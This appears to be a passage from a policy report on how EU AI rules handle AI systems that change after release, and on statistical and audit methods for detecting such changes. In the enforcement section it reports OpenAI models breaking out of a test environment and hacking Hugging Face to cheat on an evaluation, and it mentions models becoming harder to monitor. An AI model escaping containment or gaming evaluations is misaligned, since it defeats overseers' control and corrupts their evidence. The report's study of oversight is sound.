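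Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026, and some may miss the deadline. A directive does not normally create duties for private companies until a country has put it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, an injured person would still have to sue under the old rules, although courts would have to interpret them in line with the new directive as far as possible.

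The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December. The preamble treats a product as newly supplied when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. Whether the rules cover a chatbot that launched earlier and has changed every month since may therefore depend on whether a later change was substantial. A claimant might want to prove that it was, while the company would prefer to classify the change as maintenance.

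### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July.

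In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported a safety unit of 100 people and a total of 200 to implement the Act. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, which would give the current unit of 36 roughly two to seven people per company. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's computation threshold unless the Commission raised it or added other criteria. The current unit may be able to read a few dozen reports a year, but it is probably too small to repeat the tests behind them.

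For the AI systems it now supervises, the AI Office can also inspect premises, order companies to preserve data, and charge them for its supervision. It can fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. If a national authority suspects a breach, the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act, whereas the GPT-4o and Grok episodes were both over in less than a week.

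The first real test of this oversight came in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. This happened during testing and did not involve a change to a product in use, but the Code covers a model's whole life, including development.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, who cites a report by Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are the right questions for judging whether an old safety report still holds. The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider under the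 model rules or ordered one to withdraw a model.

Three AI policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computation and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary. The signatories campaign for strict rules, but their point about verification has some force given a unit of 36 people.

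### Do continuing duties make the definition of change unimportant?

Some lawyers and providers may feel that the dispute over substantial modification matters little if good monitoring is in place, and for systems that change slowly they are largely right. A high-risk hiring tool must be accurate and must not discriminate throughout its use. If it fails to meet these requirements, the provider is in breach whether or not the changed version counts as a new system. Monitoring can also catch drift, which the test for substantial modification misses. In such cases, regulators would gain more from frequent performance data than from a perfect definition.

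The opposing view is that these duties work only if the provider looks for the right problem and admits what it finds. Even a company with large resources can fail to look for the right problem. GPT-4o's developer tested an update and still missed behaviour that users recognised within days. Providers also have a commercial interest in not admitting problems. A new assessment before release forces a provider to produce evidence even when it suspects nothing, while a duty to report incidents lets it decide that a pattern of complaints is not yet an incident.

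In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's language model. They found that the provider of such a system may also struggle to get the technical details it needs to show compliance, both before release and during use. Employers and applicants then have less information too. If the supplier changes its model without notice, the employer may see only that its shortlists look different.

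Who has the continuing duties also depends on how change is defined. If an employer's fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider and must monitor the tool. Otherwise, the duty stays with the vendor, which may never see the fine-tuned version. A tool in the grace period becomes subject to the duties only after a significant design change.

The two kinds of rule therefore work best together, with an assessment before large changes and monitoring for everything else. People outside the company could help catch problems that both miss. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, and the AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises. Complaints suit a public chatbot, because its users can compare answers within hours, but a rejected job applicant sees only one result and would need the vendor's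 or the employer's records to find out that the ranking had changed.

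## How can an overseer tell that a system has changed?

A rejected applicant who obtained the hiring tool's records would still have to show that its behaviour had changed, and by how much. An authority applying the AI Act's test for substantial modification would face the same problem, because the Act contains no method for measuring how a change affects compliance. The usual method is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results. This works well for a tool with a narrow task if someone has kept the old version, but it often takes more test cases than a company has.

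### Comparing two versions

For the hiring tool, a comparison has four steps:

1. Keep a complete copy of the assessed version, including its weights, instructions and settings.
2. Decide, before testing, how large a difference would matter.
3. Run both versions on the same applications, for which expert recruiters have already agreed on the right result.
4. Compare the results overall and for each group of applicants, such as older people.

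The overseer should keep comparing the system with the version that was assessed, so that a slow decline shows up. Setting the limit on acceptable change in advance prevents the vendor from choosing one that the new version happens to meet.

Suppose the old version is right about 90% of applications, and the vendor wants to detect a fall to 87%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (the test's "power"). If it tests each version on a separate random sample, it needs this many independent cases per version:

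*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Small falls take many more cases to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 cases per version, but detecting a fall to 89% takes about 14,700.

A fall within one group of applicants is harder to detect. If one applicant in ten is over 55, a sample of 1,770 contains about 177 of them, which is only enough to reliably detect a fall to about 79% in that group. Detecting a fall to 87% would take 1,770 applications from people over 55, or about 17,700 in total if the vendor samples at random.

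Running both versions on the same applications usually reduces the number of applications needed, because only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If only the old version is right on 4% of applications and only the new version is right on 1%, accuracy falls by three percentage points, and about 430 applications are enough to detect the fall. If the shares are 9% and 6%, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the vendor needs about 1,300 applications.

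A test can find no significant difference between two versions even when the new one is worse. With only 200 cases per version, the vendor would miss a fall from 90% to 87% about 85% of the time. An overseer should therefore ask for evidence that any decline is smaller than the agreed limit, as the FDA does in its acceptance criteria for medical devices.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the tool selects different people. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. If an updated tool is rerun on 1,000 past applicants and adds 40 to the shortlist while removing 40 others, the shortlist stays the same length, but the outcome has changed for 8% of applicants. Such a change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies which applications someone should review. It also misses changes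 in wording or reasoning that don't affect the outcome.

### Random variation and outdated tests

Language models often give different answers to the same input even when nobody has changed them. Most products choose each token partly at random, and the underlying probabilities also vary with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues observed this variation in the probabilities by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

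One way to detect a real change is to collect the probabilities of the first output token many times in each of two periods and compare the averages. A program then shuffles the readings between the periods to see how often chance alone produces such a large difference. In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

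*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that found 37 suspected changes in 189 commercial model services over more than four months of monitoring. None of the providers contacted confirmed a change, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot identify the cause, which could be new weights, a new instruction, new hardware, or requests sent by mistake to a badly configured server. It is best used as a cheap way to tell when a fuller test is needed.

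The hiring tool's vendor can estimate how much the tool's decisions normally vary by running the old version twice. If the two runs disagree on 5% of shortlist decisions, and the old and new versions disagree on 6%, the update has probably changed little. Disagreement on 15% would be much stronger evidence of a change.

Test sets also become outdated. Results on applications from 2024 may not show how the tool handles applications that people now write with chatbots. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The vendor should also run the old version on the fresh cases. If both versions do worse on them than on the permanent set, the applicants have probably changed rather than the tool.

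The answers recorded as correct can also become outdated. In Akhtyamov's loan-checking simulation, a test that used answers from before a rule change rejected the exactly correct version 470 times.

If a language model grades the answers, the grader may change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders, and in every pair the newer model marked either more harshly or more leniently than the older one. The direction and size of the shift varied even within one model family. A vendor that changes its grader should therefore use the new one to re-mark the answers from the system's old version before comparing scores.

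All of these comparisons depend on somebody knowing what to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no specific test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for unforeseen differences between two versions of a model. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the two versions and describes how they differ. A blind test on other answers then checks whether the description distinguishes the versions. A person still has to decide whether the difference matters.

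### What users can know about an update

Recruiters may be unable to explain why a tool now gives the same application a different result, even if the vendor knows how the tool has changed. Ferrario and Hatherley call this "update opacity". Announcing every update would overwhelm users, but if vendors announced none, users would keep relying on habits they formed with an older version.

One proposal is to measure several aspects of the system at release and again after each update. The provider adds up the absolute differences from the original values and informs users if the total exceeds a preset threshold. Suppose a hiring tool starts with an accuracy of 90% and shortlists older applicants at 95% of the rate for younger ones. After an update, both figures are 91%. The total difference is 1 + 4 = 5 points, so with a threshold of 4 the provider would inform recruiters, even if its plan allowed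 accuracy as low as 85% and a ratio as low as 90%.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with an invented hospital system that recommends where to treat stroke patients. After new scanner software changes the images, the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system recommends transferring some elderly patients to a specialist centre more often. They suggest a short notice on the doctor's screen saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, with details one tap away and a full record for auditors.

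Nobody has tested the threshold or the notice in practice. The rule would catch the change in the stroke system only if the provider had chosen to measure results for older patients or the frequency of transfers. If the provider measured only overall performance, the small improvement might not cross the threshold.

### Testing a training procedure instead of one version

An overseer who compares two versions of a tool learns little about the next one, which matters if the tool retrains regularly. Choi and colleagues propose documenting the "recipe", which is everything except chance that determines the result of training: the starting model, data, procedure and software. A "recipe card" lists the minimum acceptable score, how many times the developer ran the recipe, how many runs scored below the minimum, and an upper limit on the true failure rate. None of the 300 published model descriptions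 they surveyed reported how often training failed.

A few successful runs are only weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. If a recipe fails 10% of the time, the chance that five runs all succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For 22 runs, the chance is 0.9²², or just under 10%, so 22 successes without a failure give 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10%. The table shows the cost of the runs needed to support stricter claims, if none fails, for the smallest and one of the largest models in the study.

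| Highest acceptable failure rate | Confidence | Runs needed | Cost compared with one run | Computing time, BERT-base (110 million parameters) | Computing time, Qwen3-14B (about 15 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 | 22 times | 2.6 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 59 times | 6.9 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 459 | 459 times | 54 minutes | 20 hours |

Choi and colleagues tested 36 recipes for training models to detect false answers, running each recipe 59 times. Approving every recipe whose average score met the minimum would have let through 27, including 15 that failed in more than 10% of runs. Using recipe cards let through nine and excluded all 15. It also excluded three recipes with observed failure rates below 10%, because 59 runs were too few to be sure about them.

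The main limitation is that a card doesn't cover training on new data. One procedure never failed in 59 runs on the original task but failed in 20 of 29 on a related one. A vendor that retrains its hiring tool on each year's applications therefore can't rely on last year's card. The cards are most useful for choosing a training procedure, and the vendor still has to test each version it releases. The minimum score can include a separate requirement for each group of applicants.

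### Approving or rejecting each change

In the loan-checking simulation described earlier, Akhtyamov tested every change the agent proposed to its own instructions or tools. This "admission gate" blocked harmful changes of the kind that a simpler check let through.

The gate runs the current and proposed versions on the same *n* past cases. If the proposed version corrects *b* errors and introduces *c* new ones of the same kind, the improvement is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The lower end of the improvement's 95% confidence interval must be above zero. The 0.5% limit on new errors then applies to all cases the current version gets right.

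Akhtyamov gives an example of why both conditions matter. The agent proposed ignoring one type of warning about applicants. Among 4,561 harmless cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points with an interval from 5.5 to 6.9. But the gate rejected the proposal, which would also have made the agent wrong on 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 cases it had been getting right, mostly by clearing people it should have flagged.

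The results are encouraging but leave a lot untested:

- Neither the agent nor the program proposing changes was a language model, and the list of possible changes always included the right one.
- The data contained no protected characteristics such as age or sex, so the experiment did not test fairness.
- Only one component and one rule changed at a time.
- The separate cases used to check for harm came from the same stream as the gate's own test cases, which makes the absence of harmful changes less impressive.

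The limit is also hard to set. At 0.5%, it sometimes blocked the right repair. Raising it to 1% fixed this without letting through any harmful change, but Akhtyamov tried the higher limit on only one of the three types of rule change.

### Scoring drift in groups of agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for several agents working together. It combines 12 measures in four categories: consistency of responses (30% of the score), use of tools (25%), coordination between agents (25%), and limits on behaviour, such as how often people have to intervene (20%). The agents' first 20 interactions are the baseline, and a score of 1 means perfect stability. A score that stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions triggers an alarm.

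All of Rath's evidence is simulated, although *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls the study empirical. In 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures depend on how Rath modelled the agents, so they are not estimates of how often real agents drift.

Like Ferrario's trustworthiness level, a single score can hide a serious failure. If coordination fell to 0.2 while the other three categories stayed at 0.95, the index would be 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76, which is too high to trigger an alarm. Yet agents that correctly adapted to a new employment law might trigger one. The 12 measures could be a useful checklist, but an overseer should look at them separately and also test whether the agents' decisions are right.

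### Snapshots and outside access

*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends keeping versioned snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and operating rules, which an engineer needs to find out why the agent has changed. It also recommends that the provider monitor the agent's behaviour against the original assessment and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification.

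If another company runs the model, snapshots of the agent alone are not enough because, as Akhtyamov points out, that company can update the model while the agent's instructions stay the same. Reproducing past behaviour also requires a fixed model version, the settings that control randomness, and a record of what each tool returned. For the hiring agent, that includes the web pages it read about an applicant, since those pages may have changed. Akhtyamov's system keeps a log in which every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone checking it can detect a deleted or reordered entry.

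Outsiders have far less information about whether a system has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic identified the tested version precisely, and some of its results came from other versions. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of different models across ten documented releases in 19 months. Six of the nine companies also had terms that restrict, or could restrict, independent benchmarking.

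Better identification of versions is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models for other companies, labels every version with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that a version is identical to the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers also disclose changes to components such as system prompts and filters, update their documentation when behaviour drifts, and repeat the full evaluation when abilities change substantially. They also suggest legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

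An auditor needs different access depending on the question:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Has anything changed since last month? | Ordinary access to the service, and last month's responses to the same inputs |
| Is this the version in the test report? | A fixed identifier that covers the weights, instructions and filters |
| Has performance fallen for older applicants? | Both versions, enough cases with known right answers, and the applicants' ages |
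| Why did the agent change? | Snapshots, logs and recorded tool responses |
| How often does retraining fail? | The training procedure, the data and enough computing power to repeat it |

Authorities can demand documentation and source code under the AI Act, but a researcher or a rejected applicant usually has only ordinary access. For the small models that Choi and colleagues studied, getting the training data would be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computation. They suggest that the auditor run the tests at the company if the data cannot leave it.

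### Which legal questions can a test answer?

| Legal question | Can a test answer it? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has performance fallen? | Yes, within a margin of error and for the kinds of cases tested | A preserved baseline |
| Is the system within its planned limits? | Yes, if the plan gives measurable limits | The plan |
| Does it still meet the legal requirements? | Partly | Evidence on matters such as human oversight and documentation |
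| Did the provider foresee the change? | No | Documents from the initial assessment |
| Is the intended purpose the same? | No | Instructions, sales materials and records of use |

Performance is the easiest to test because providers of high-risk systems will have to declare an expected level of accuracy in the instructions for use. An authority could compare the current version's accuracy with that figure. But the Act does not prescribe how to measure accuracy, so the authority would also need the provider's original test method.

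Two providers with identical test results can have different duties, because whether a change counts as foreseen depends on what the provider wrote down beforehand. A dated, tamper-evident record would help settle disputes about when a provider wrote its plan. The behaviour-based test for modified general-purpose models has a similar limit, since it can show that a model behaves differently but not who should have expected the change.

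The purpose can change without any measurable change in the system. For example, if a retailer starts using the hiring tool for promotions, a test on old job applications may show no difference. The tool's logs might show that staff had started uploading performance reviews, but someone would still have to compare that use with the vendor's stated purpose.
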